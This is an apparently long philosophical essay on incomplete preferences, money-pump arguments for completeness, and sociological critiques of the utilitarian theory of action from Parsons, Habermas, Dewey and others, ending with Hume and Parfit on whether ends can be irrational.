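Uncertainty about how the careers will turn out can't fully explain why the would-be poet fails the small-improvement test. An expected-utility maximiser with that uncertainty averages over the possible outcomes and gets one number for each career. If the two numbers are equal, a dollar breaks the tie, and if they aren't, she already has a preference, so she would pass the test. The would-be poet might instead have such numbers without being able to tell what they are. This is harder to rule out, but it preserves completeness by crediting her with a preference that makes no difference to what she does.

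John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. Suppose the poet's income stays fixed while the lawyer's salary rises a dollar at a time. Poetry is clearly better at the lowest salaries, and law is clearly better at the highest. If there were a middle zone in which neither was better, it would presumably have blurred edges. At some salaries near the upper edge, it would be false that poetry is better but unclear whether law is. Broome thinks this asymmetry would be enough to make law better, so it would not be unclear after all. The zone would therefore need exact edges, which is hard to believe. He concludes that there is no such zone, only a range of salaries in which it is vague which career is better. His critics deny that the asymmetry would make law better.

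Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue more generally in *The Case for Comparability* (2023) that whenever a comparative such as "taller" or "better" applies to two things at all, one of them is at least as tall, or at least as good, as the other. Part of their case is that ordinary inferences depend on this principle. If it failed, "the law job is no worse than the other" wouldn't imply "the law job is at least as good".

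Both arguments are about what is better, but an agent's preferences can have gaps even if facts about betterness don't. If it is vague which career is better, someone trying to choose the better one may have no settled preference. A common way to model vagueness is to collect all the acceptable ways of making a word precise and count a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. The usual model of preferential gaps has the same form.

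### One agent, several utility functions

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness and kept transitivity, independence and a version of continuity. They proved that a set of utility functions can represent the resulting preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

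Here are three options with their values on two functions:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| A+ | 11 | 0 |

The agent prefers A+ to A because A+ is higher on the first function and equal on the second. It has a preference gap between A and B because the two functions rank them in opposite orders, and the gap remains between A+ and B. No single function can represent preferences that contain such a gap.

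In this example, no increase in A's value on the first function would make it beat B, because B would still be ahead on the second. Most defenders of gaps have a less extreme case in mind, since almost anyone would give up poetry for a high enough salary. Suppose both functions count both columns, but one doubles the first column and the other doubles the second. A then scores 20 and 10, and B scores 10 and 20. An improved option (x, 0) scores 2x and x, so the gap remains while x is between 10 and 20, and the improved option beats B once x reaches 20.

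Beliefs can have the same structure. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The result is a convex set of expected-utility functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. Including the averages doesn't change the rankings, because if two functions each give one option at least as high a value as another, so does any weighted average of them.

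### Best options and unbeaten options

"Choose the best option" gives no guidance to an agent that can't rank its only two options, A and B. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if the agent prefers no alternative to it. The same options are optimal and maximal when preferences are complete, but if the agent can't rank A and B, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If it insisted on an optimal option, it would never move, but it can walk to either one without acting against its preferences.

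Under this rule, the agent may choose either A or B when they are the only options. If A+ is also available, it may choose A+ or B but not A. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because A and B are both acceptable choices from the smaller menu, but only B remains acceptable when A+ is added. An observer who saw the agent choose often enough could therefore tell that no single ordering explained its choices.

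Levi's own rule was stricter. He allowed only options that are best on at least one of the agent's utility functions or on a weighted average of them. Suppose a third option, C, is worth 4 on both functions. Sen's rule permits C because neither A nor B beats it on both functions. C is worth more than A on the second and more than B on the first. Levi's rule excludes C because, on any weighted average of the two functions, either A or B is worth at least 5.

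### The money pump for completeness

Thornley credits the simplest money pump for completeness to Chang, in 1997. The collector owns the egg, and has a gap between the egg and the album that a dollar's difference doesn't remove. An organiser offers her the album in exchange for the egg. If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She knows about both offers from the start. She may accept the first because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and the second because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

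Unlike the professor in the dean's office, the collector can refuse either offer without acting against her preferences. If she refuses the second, the organiser has merely swapped an album for an egg. Gustafsson calls a scheme like this non-forcing and considers it a poor way to exploit anyone. His own version has four offers, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg for $1.
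2. Keep the egg for $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson assumes that she is cautious, meaning she won't go on to a later choice where she might reasonably end up with something worse than she can have now, unless she might also end up with something she prefers.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, she takes the album, because refusing it risks paying $1 for it later and she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might choose either. At the first offer, she can have the egg minus $1. If she refuses, she may end up with the egg minus $2, and at best she gets the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg minus $1. So she pays the dollar.

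The argument depends on the claim that rationality requires caution. Gustafsson defends this claim by asking where someone who accepts both offers in the simple pump has gone wrong. He says the mistake must be the first swap, because by the second the free egg is gone and she has no preference between what remains. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so he concludes that the first swap is irrational even if she later refuses the second, and even if she was certain all along that she would.

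### Remembering what one has refused

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option if one has already turned down something one strictly prefers to it. Once the collector has given up the egg for the album, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. In the four-offer pump she refuses to pay $1 for the egg, so she also refuses to pay $2. If she then refuses the album, she will refuse to pay $1 for it. She ends up with either the egg or the album without paying anything.

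Thornley also proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because she prefers A to B, so she must choose C. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers A to C, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and taken A.

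Petersen gives a formal version, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent looks at the plans still open to it, sets aside any that another beats, and picks one of the rest that no acceptable plan beat earlier. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether it faces chance events or knows exactly what will happen. The agent's preferences needn't be fully transitive either, as long as no cycle in them contains a strict preference. But the condition about earlier plans is needed, because an agent that reasons backward and treats any unbeaten option as equally acceptable can still end up worse off than it had to be.

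Under this policy, the collector's choices depend on her history. Someone who never owned the egg might take the egg minus a dollar over the album, while the collector, with the same preferences and the same two options, always refuses. Gustafsson regards the forgone egg as a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect her choice now.

This objection has more force against McClennen's resolute chooser, who has to turn down something it now prefers. The collector's preferences leave her choice open, so something else has to settle it, and remembering what she gave up is at least as good a way as tossing a coin. The policy requires a reliable memory and a reliable refusal of the egg minus a dollar, but she doesn't have to believe that accepting it would be irrational. Gustafsson can still call her first swap irrational, but the supposed mistake never leads to a loss, and avoiding losses was the reason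 for caring about money pumps.

### Whether the gaps survive

Another worry is that the policy gradually removes the gaps in the collector's preferences. After the first swap she always picks the album over the egg minus a dollar, as if she preferred it. If every choice adds another fixed pattern like this, she may end up behaving like someone with complete preferences.

Petersen replies that what an agent chooses is different from what its preferences permit. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will arrive, but if we put it back at the start, it may head for the water. He also proves that if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, its choice among the outcomes that were acceptable at the start remains open. If it discovers new outcomes, it may lose some of this freedom, but not all. When outcomes are ranked within separate classes but not between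 them, at least one outcome from each class stays open.

The proof of this last guarantee applies only when the outcomes divide into separate classes. They don't in the version of the earlier example where raising A's value from 10 to 20 makes it better than B, because the improved A can be compared with both A and B, although A and B can't be compared with each other.

Commenting on Petersen's post, John Wentworth objected that an agent which settles on a plan at the outset will then act as though its preferences were complete. He added that for some purposes, such as designing an AI system that lets people shut it down, actual behaviour is what matters. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Both points seem right, because a single ordering can fit one run of choices without predicting the next.

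Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. They treat such an agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both of them prefer it. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

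John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, they have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they agree in advance to give up their vetoes, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David. If the second situation were twice as likely as the first, John could still give up his veto every time, and David could give up his only half the time. The chance of anchovy would then stay the same, and the entire chance of mushroom would shift to pepperoni.

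After signing the agreement, which involves no randomisation, the pair acts as though it ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences. They offer the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses, including that the pair looks ahead when it signs the agreement but not when it trades, and that both members must have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

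Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only this short-sighted veto rule. If the pair knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can plan to make both swaps. He added that a short-sighted agent won't always benefit from completing its preferences. Suppose it must choose between A and B. There is a 50% chance that choosing B would lead to an offer of A+; otherwise, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. Whichever option the agent commits to, it has a 50% chance of missing an improvement.

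Planning ahead handles successive swaps. In the example with numbers, though, the pair receives only one offer, and the gain comes from averaging over two situations, only one of which will arise. If the pair plans for both in advance and values gambles with its two utility functions, it will plan to accept whichever offer comes, and so will act as though it had ranked the toppings. More generally, if an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomise among finitely many plans, any plan that no other plan beats also maximises some weighted average of those functions. The weights may differ in the next problem, so the agent still has no lasting utility function. The result also assumes that the agent should value gambles by their averages, which is disputed when it can't rank the prizes.

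### Gambles between unranked prizes

Caspar Hare raised the problem in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose a coin toss decided which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album. Someone then put a dollar in the left box. The collector can take one box but doesn't know how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | egg | album |
| Left box | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

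Each box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, and only the left one includes a dollar, so it seems obvious that she should take the left box. But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds the album and a dollar and the right box holds the egg, and she has no preference between them. If it landed tails, the egg and the album are swapped, and she still has no preference. So she knows that she wouldn't prefer the left box if she could see inside both. Philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening, because she can't see which prize comes with the sweetener, in this case the dollar.

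The model with several utility functions recommends the left box. If the egg is worth (10, 0), the album (0, 10), and the dollar adds 1 on the first function, the right box averages (5, 5) and the left box (6, 5). Francis and Gustafsson also recommend the left box, starting from the idea that she should defer to what she would think if she could see inside. Suppose instead that both boxes contained eggs and a coin toss had decided which one got the dollar. If she could see inside, she would certainly not be indifferent between the boxes, yet she ought to be indifferent now. So lacking an attitude when fully informed isn't always a reason to lack it beforehand, and defenders of deference need to explain why preference differs from indifference in this respect.

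Their positive argument introduces a third prize that is clearly worse than the other two. Take an apple and an orange, which the agent can't rank, and some poison. With apple and poison as the prizes of a coin toss, surely it doesn't matter which one goes with heads. The same is true of orange and poison. Now compare four gambles on three equally likely events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
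|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

From each gamble to the next, one fruit swaps places with the poison and the remaining prize stays where it is. If the agent can ignore an event on which two gambles give the same prize, it should be indifferent at every step, and so, by transitivity, between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in that the apple and the orange are swapped. So it doesn't matter which fruit goes with which event either, even though the agent can't rank the fruits. Likewise, the collector should be indifferent between the right box and a box with its two prizes reversed. The left box is that reversed box with a dollar added whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer the left box to the right one.

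Someone who defends the Allais choices will reject the assumption that events with the same prize can be ignored. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to sign John and David's agreement, which has the same structure as the boxes. The agreement replaces mushroom with anchovy in one situation and anchovy with pepperoni in the other. The pair has no joint preference for either change, but together the changes leave the overall chance of anchovy the same and replace the chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni.

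Lederman describes a case that is harder for the model with several utility functions. A shopper likes both apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. One possible trade would gain her four apples and lose her two oranges, and another would gain her four oranges and lose her two apples. She doesn't prefer either trade to what she already has. She is then offered a gamble that gives her an even chance of each trade. On average the gamble gains her one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like, so the model implies that she prefers the gamble. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither of them to what she has.

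Lederman proposes negative dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Hardly anyone would dispute this when preferences are complete. He proves that negative dominance conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps like those in his example, and he constructs a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and weakens independence. Negative dominance doesn't rule out taking the left box, because the collector prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without one.

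Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance with an example about pay. A new employee can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values money and holidays in proportion to their amount, the fixed package is better in both respects. It seems reasonable for her to prefer the fixed package to the coin toss, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the other packages on its own, but negative dominance forbids this. Francis and Gustafsson think the principle gives too much weight to overall rankings and too little to the things that make an outcome worth having.

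Repeating Lederman's gamble also casts doubt on negative dominance. If the shopper plays twice, she has a 50% chance of winning one trade of each kind, which leaves her with two extra apples and two extra oranges. She prefers that to what she has now, so the principle no longer rules out a preference for playing. She could refuse one round but accept two, even though the rounds are identical.

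## The sociologists' critique of the utilitarian theory of action

Both sides in the disputes over money pumps and preferential gaps assume an agent who already has preferences. Since the 1930s, sociologists have asked where those preferences come from, and many doubt that a theory of action can leave that question unanswered.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave this complaint its most influential form. In *The Structure of Social Action*, Parsons (1937) criticises the utilitarian theory of action, which explains what people do as the efficient pursuit of whatever ends they have. He uses "utilitarian" in a technical sense, and the theory is distinct from utilitarianism in ethics, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He accepts that people fit means to ends efficiently to some degree and under some conditions, but denies that this is all there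 is to explain.

### Four features of the model

In *The Unit Act of Action Systems* (1937), a section of the same book, Parsons divides conduct into single acts, each involving an actor, an end, a situation and a "normative orientation". The end is a future state of affairs that won't come about, or won't last, unless the actor does something. The situation consists of conditions the actor can't change and means the actor can use. The normative orientation is a standard that guides the choice of means. *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, a paper that defends Parsons, mentions one of his examples, a student handing in a paper. If her end is to pass the course, the deadline is a condition and the library is a means. A website that sells essays is also a means, and whether she would use it depends on her standard.

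Parsons thinks every act involves some standard, but the only standard in the utilitarian theory is efficiency. He sums up that theory in four features: "atomism, rationality, empiricism and randomness of ends".

- Atomism means treating society as a collection of separate acts by separate people.
- Rationality means that actors choose efficient means, and that scientific knowledge is the only test of whether they have. Anyone who chooses otherwise is ignorant or mistaken. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher whom Parsons treats as typical of the tradition, explained religion in this way, as an error that science would replace.
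- Empiricism, in Parsons's unusual sense, means mistaking a theory for a description of the whole of reality, when it covers only one aspect.
- Ends are random because the theory contains no account of why someone has one end and not another, or of how one person's ends are related to anyone else's.

The ordering model leaves ends just as open. Four drinks make six pairs, and Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire allows three answers for each pair, so an agent can answer it in 729 ways. Only 75 of these are transitive. The model does not favour any of the 75 or explain why most people in one town prefer tea and most in another prefer coffee.

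The model is less atomistic than Parsons's target in one respect. Parsons held that systems of action have properties that no single act has, and transitivity is one such property, since nobody could detect a cycle from one choice. But transitivity only connects the choices of one person, and Parsons mainly wanted to know what connects the choices of different people.

### Unexplained or determined

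Parsons argued that the utilitarian theory faces a dilemma. Spelled out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The theory explains an act only by its efficiency, given the actor's ends and knowledge of the situation.
2. The theory is a complete account of action.
3. Ends either vary independently of the actor's situation or depend on it.
4. If they vary independently, nothing gives them a pattern, so they are random.
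5. If they depend on the situation, they are really part of the conditions, and the actor doesn't choose them.

The theorist must therefore accept either that ends are random or that nobody chooses them. In the passage that *Overcoming Structure and Agency* quotes, Parsons says that the conditions in the last step are mainly heredity and environment. For Parsons the actor is a self and not an organism, so even the actor's body and heredity belong to the situation.

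Ends can also depend on what the actor knows about the situation. In a passage from *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that the blog Social Theory Applied quotes, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguishes ends that innate or acquired dispositions produce, as hunger produces the aim of eating, from ends that the facts determine, as when a trader sees that only one deal is profitable and so aims to make it. Habermas considers both cases equally deterministic.

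Much of the argument depends on the second step, from "unexplained" to "random". A theory without an account of ends doesn't imply that ends have no pattern, just as the laws of motion don't imply that the planets started out in random places. Parsons can take this step only because his utilitarians believe that their theory is complete, which he doesn't believe of any theory. He compares a theory to a searchlight and calls the facts outside its beam "residual categories", which the theorist can describe only as whatever the theory leaves out. A utilitarian who admits that ends are a residual category doesn't have to claim that they are random, but still can't explain them.

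The last step is too strong. If heredity and environment explain people's most basic ends, then people don't choose those ends, but they may still make other choices. Suppose a woman loves music because her parents taught her the piano. She didn't choose to love music, but she still chooses between concerts, and knowing her taste helps to predict what she will do if ticket prices rise.

### Shared norms

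Parsons's solution was to add shared norms to the theory. The student who refuses to buy an essay may agree that the website would be the most efficient way to pass, but she shares a standard of honesty with her teachers and classmates. The standard rules out one of the means and also shapes her end, since she wants a pass she has earned. Her end isn't random, because other people have learned to want the same thing. The standard also differs from a condition like the deadline, because she can violate it and keeping to it takes effort. The lecture notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 319* treat effort as a separate problem for the utilitarian theory, which doesn't explain what moves people to act. Parsons's answer is that people are actively committed to their ends.

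Norms also make it possible to go wrong without getting any facts wrong, which an actor cannot do if efficiency is the only standard. A student who buys an essay, escapes detection and passes has made no factual mistake, but she has failed by a standard she accepts.

Norms seem to raise the same dilemma, though, because people learn them from parents and teachers, who are part of their environment. Parsons can reply that he meant "environment" in the biological sense, as something that acts on people whether or not they understand it. A norm influences the student only through her understanding of what it requires. This makes norms different from heredity and climate, but she still may not have chosen her norms, just as the woman in the earlier example didn't choose her love of music.

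Parsons also wanted norms to solve what he called the problem of order, which he found in Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that rational people pursuing their own ends would come into conflict, and that only an absolute ruler could keep the peace. *Overcoming Structure and Agency* objects that such a ruler takes away the independence the theory started from. Spencer relied instead on a self-regulating mechanism through which everyone's pursuit of self-interest would satisfy as many wants as possible. Parsons agreed with the French sociologist Émile Durkheim that order depends on shared norms.

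*Overcoming Structure and Agency* goes further and concludes that independent individuals with unrelated ends couldn't cooperate at all, which is too strong. Drivers with different destinations all benefit from keeping to the same side of the road, and none of them would gain by switching alone. A baker and a bookseller can trade because they want different things. Norms matter more when someone, such as a borrower about to leave town, would gain by breaking a rule that others keep.

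Parsons supports his theory by claiming that four writers arrived at parts of it separately: Durkheim, the economists Alfred Marshall and Vilfredo Pareto, and the German sociologist Max Weber. He finds almost no influence among them and takes their agreement as a strong sign that they had observed the facts correctly. But Parsons chose the four writers and decided which of their ideas counted as the same, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent observations would be.

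In work published after his death in 1920, Weber divided action into four types: instrumentally rational, value-rational, emotional and habitual. Action is instrumentally rational when people weigh means, ends and side effects against each other. It is value-rational when they do something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever the prospects of success. A pacifist who refuses to fight, knowing that her refusal will save nobody, is acting value-rationally. Weber observed that the more absolute the value, the more irrational such action looks from an instrumental point of view.

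Value-rational action need not violate the ordering axioms. If the pacifist ranks every option without fighting above every option with it, and uses her other concerns to break ties, her preferences are complete and transitive. They have the same form as those of Helen, who considers a car's acceleration only when fuel efficiency is equal. The pacifist may violate continuity, however, if she would refuse even the smallest risk of having to fight in exchange for some other benefit.

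### Habermas's charge against Parsons

Habermas agreed with Parsons that order depends on norms, but thought Parsons had added them to the wrong model. According to Social Theory Applied, Parsons kept the core of the utilitarian concept of action because he still understood freedom as a choice between means to given ends.

Parsons's wording supports this charge only in part. He says explicitly that actors can choose ends as well as means. But he defines normative orientation in terms of the choice of means to an end that the actor already has. Although he wanted norms to shape ends, his definition of an act doesn't show how they could.

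Habermas's deeper objection is that Parsons starts with one actor at a time. A norm exists because several people recognise it, so an account of a single actor's choice can't explain what it is to follow one. *Overcoming Structure and Agency* makes a related point with an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Saul Kripke's version, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. Every sum they have done so far fits addition, which gives 125, but it also fits a rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases. The paper concludes that a rule can't make one person's conduct regular on its own, and that people need a community that agrees on how to apply it. It credits Parsons with the same insight. But if the argument is right, adding a norm to a single actor's choice doesn't settle what that actor will do, which supports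 Habermas.

Habermas's alternative is communicative action, in which people coordinate by giving each other reasons that the others are free to reject. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to stop drumming at night. He could offer her money or threaten to call the police. Either would change the consequences of drumming without changing how she ranks them. Or he could tell her that his baby can't sleep, and she might come to think she ought to stop. A utility function can represent her preferences before and after this conversation, but it doesn't explain why one reason persuaded her when another would not have.

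### Ends that form along the way

Parsons assumed that actors have an end before they act. The American philosopher John Dewey had rejected this assumption in the 1920s. He thought that people are always already doing something, mostly out of habit, and form aims when a habit runs into difficulty. For example, people were already shooting and throwing things before they set up targets, which they did to make the activity more skilful and interesting. Dewey called such aims "ends-in-view" and thought that they guide what people are doing and change as people find out what it involves.

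The German sociologist Hans Joas built a theory of action on this idea in *The Creativity of Action* (1992). He argued that people often start with only a vague goal and work out what they want as they discover what they can do. Someone might take up the piano to please her parents, become absorbed in Bach and end up wanting to compose. She didn't take lessons in order to compose, since she had no such aim when she began. Joas criticised Parsons as well as economists on these grounds, because shared norms also give actors aims before they act.

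Rational choice theory applies the economic model of action throughout the social sciences. Josh Whitford argued in 2002 that most of its critics had conceded too much by treating habit, duty and the like as exceptions to the normal case, the efficient pursuit of given ends. He called the underlying picture a portfolio model, in which people carry a fairly stable set of beliefs and desires from one situation to the next. Like Dewey, he denied that means and ends can be separated as this model requires.

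A decision theorist could describe the pianist as someone who was uncertain how much she would enjoy composing and then found out. This description works if she already had the taste. If years of practice created it, she had no existing taste to be uncertain about and could only predict what she would become. Her choices alone may not show which description is right. Pragmatists such as Dewey therefore have a plausible account of how some ends arise, but have not shown that all ends do so in this way, since hunger, for example, arises before people act to satisfy it.

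Unlike Parsons, the pragmatists can explain ends without treating them as products of either shared norms or biology. The pianist's new end depends partly on her situation, since she needed the lessons, and partly on what she did in them. Because her own activity is one of the causes, the explanation still includes her choice.

The French sociologist Alain Caillé also criticises utilitarian explanation, arguing that neither self-interest nor obedience to norms can account for giving. He draws on a 1925 essay on gifts in which the anthropologist Marcel Mauss described societies where people are obliged to give, to accept and to give in return, although they present their gifts as voluntary. In 1981 Caillé helped to found an anti-utilitarian movement in the social sciences, whose acronym, MAUSS, honours the anthropologist. Caillé names four motives that may all lie behind an ordinary dinner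 invitation: self-interest, concern for others, obligation and freedom. He argues that no explanation should reduce these motives to one another.

If a host gives a dinner both to make the guests happy and out of a sense of duty, an economist can put both motives into the host's utility function, so mixed motives alone don't refute the model. Caillé's stronger point is that the motive affects what the act is. If the host treats the dinner as payment for a future favour, and the guests realise this, it stops being a gift. An observer who records only "served dinner" can't tell the gift from the payment.

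### Replies from the utilitarian side

*Overcoming Structure and Agency* reports that in 1979 the sociologist Charles Camic accused Parsons of misdescribing Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and of creating a myth to justify the theory he already wanted to propose. Mill, for instance, thought that education and social life shape what people desire. If so, he accepted neither random ends nor ends fixed by biology, and had avoided both before Parsons was born. The paper answers that Parsons was really attacking individualism, above all the rational actor of economics, and that his section on "The Utilitarian System" doesn't even discuss Mill or Bentham. Camic's criticism still damages Parsons's claim to describe a historical tradition, but it does little to defend the ordering model, which fits Parsons's description much better than Mill does.

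The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker accepted fixed ends in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They counted time and skill among the things that determine a price. Suppose a novice needs an hour of music to get one unit of enjoyment, and an experienced listener needs half an hour. If this lower price makes the experienced listener want more than twice as many units, she will spend more time listening than the novice does. Stigler and Becker would attribute the extra listening to her greater skill at producing the same enjoyment, rather than to an acquired taste for music.

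For Stigler and Becker, people still choose between means, and their theory needs no other kind of choice. But the theory assumes that tastes are stable, and Stigler and Becker recommend this assumption as a research strategy because it forces economists to look for measurable causes. When the cause is a skill that nobody can measure separately, the explanation risks becoming empty, because some unseen change in skill could account for any change in behaviour. The assumption also does not explain why people have these basic tastes and not others. Becker looked to biology for part of the answer, as Parsons predicted such theorists would.

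The American sociologist James Coleman mostly took ends as given, and tried to derive norms from them in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). On his account, people want a norm when someone else's conduct affects them and they can't control it any other way. Suppose dropping litter saves a passer-by trouble worth 2 and harms each of ten neighbours by 1. The neighbours together would gain 10 from stopping it. But if telling off the passer-by takes trouble worth 3, no neighbour will do it alone to avoid a harm of 1. If the other nine each show gratitude worth 0.5 to whoever speaks up, that neighbour gains 2.5 overall. Coleman thought that such rewards were easier to provide in close-knit groups, where showing approval takes little effort.

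Coleman thus accepts that his theory leaves most ends unexplained, but denies that this makes order impossible. He explains some ends by arguing that parents may instil norms in their children because this takes less effort than watching them all the time. Habermas's objection to earlier theories applies to him too. Social Theory Applied quotes Habermas as saying that individual calculations can show at most that everyone would like people to follow a norm, not why anyone feels bound by it. Coleman's neighbours have a reason to want less litter and to reward whoever speaks up, but the passer-by has no reason to feel guilty. Coleman can say that upbringing produces the guilt, but that doesn't explain whether the guilt responds to any good reason, which also concerned Habermas.

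The simplest defence of the utilitarian theory is that it was never meant to explain ends. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics studies how people use scarce means and takes their ends as given, leaving psychologists and sociologists to explain those ends. On this view, ends are unexplained within the theory but not random. The notes for University of Regina students reply that a theory which leaves out ends is hardly comprehensive, and that ends outside the theory may be products of instinct or environment. The first point is correct, but Robbins didn't need the theory to be comprehensive. The second doesn't follow, because the sciences left to explain ends include sociology.

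Parsons defends his own theory in much the same way. He points out that a bridge consists of atoms, but that someone studying why people cross it doesn't need to be a physicist. They only need to know the bridge's relevant properties, which they can take as given. An economist can likewise take people's ends as given. The comparison fails only if ends change as people act on them, as the pragmatists claim, because a bridge doesn't change when people cross it. The pragmatists therefore pose a harder problem for the thin theory than Parsons does.

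### What this means for the ordering axioms

These criticisms are about explanation and don't show that any end is irrational, though some philosophers argue separately that some are. If Parsons is right, shared norms explain why people in a society want similar things, but they would explain a taste for public executions in the same way as a love of honesty. Weber went further and denied that science could settle conflicts between ultimate values.

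Parsons and Weber did not attack the ordering axioms either. Parsons wanted to know how people's ends come to form a system, and a system of ends needs some order of priority. Weber explicitly allowed that an instrumentally rational actor might take competing wants as given and rank them by urgency, which he compared to the economists' principle of marginal utility. Habermas's objection concerns how reasons change people's rankings, not whether each ranking is complete and transitive. Stigler, Becker and Coleman rely on the axioms.

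Caillé comes closer to denying completeness. If self-interest and obligation have no common measure, a host might be unable to rank an evening alone against a dinner she feels she owes. Levi thought such conflicts between values could leave options unranked. But having several motives doesn't show that a person's preferences are incomplete. People often weigh duty against convenience and reach a definite answer, and Caillé's argument is about what the motives are, not whether people can rank the results.

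The pragmatists' claims affect the axioms most directly. Before her first lesson, the pianist may not rank composing against performing, because neither means anything to her yet. Her preferences are then incomplete, but not because her values conflict. Her preferences may also change over time, and the money-pump arguments apply only to agents whose preferences stay the same. Suppose the candidate in the dean's office accepts each new contract because working under the last one has changed what she wants from a career. After three swaps she has her original contract again and is $60 poorer, but her preferences were not cyclic at any point. Whether she has wasted the money depends on whether she should judge the swaps by what she wanted at the start, what she wants now, or what she wanted each time she paid.

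## The philosophical case that ends can be irrational

Parsons complained that the utilitarian theory of action leaves ends unexplained. Some philosophers object that it also leaves ends beyond criticism. According to the ordering model, people who have consistent preferences, know the facts and choose accordingly are rational, whatever they want.

### Hume and the ordering model

David Hume wrote in 1739 that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hubin reconstructs his argument in *Irrational Desires* (1991). Hume thought that reason deals only with truth and falsity. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, but desires don't represent anything, so a desire can conflict with reason only through a belief that accompanies it. For example, if a man wants a garlic necklace because he irrationally believes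 in vampires, his desire is irrational only because his belief is.

Hubin thinks Hume was largely right that desires can't be irrational, but argued for it badly. A gambler may know that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the last, care only about winning, and still turn down better odds on red because there has been a run of reds. Her bet is irrational even though her beliefs are in order. Since an act can be irrational without being false, Hume can't show that desires are never irrational merely by saying that they are neither true nor false.

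Hubin's own "neo-Humean" position is that any basic desire that could be satisfied gives a person some reason to act on it. A basic desire is one the person doesn't have for the sake of anything else. Hubin accepts that such a desire can be bad to have. For example, a desire to watch television late every night may get in the way of things the viewer cares about more.

The ordering model is stricter than Hume in one respect, because it rules out some combinations of preferences, but only on the basis of their pattern. If a set of preferences is complete, transitive and satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the set that reverses every preference does too, because its utility function is the original with a minus sign in front. A saint and someone who ranks everything in the opposite order could therefore obey the axioms equally well. Hume's view is closely related to the orthogonality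 thesis about AI, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Economists haven't always kept to this neutrality. According to a review of Amartya Sen's work in The New York Review of Books, they have tested either whether people efficiently pursue ends presumed to be selfish or, more minimally, only whether people are consistent.

### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

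In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future much as other people do, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

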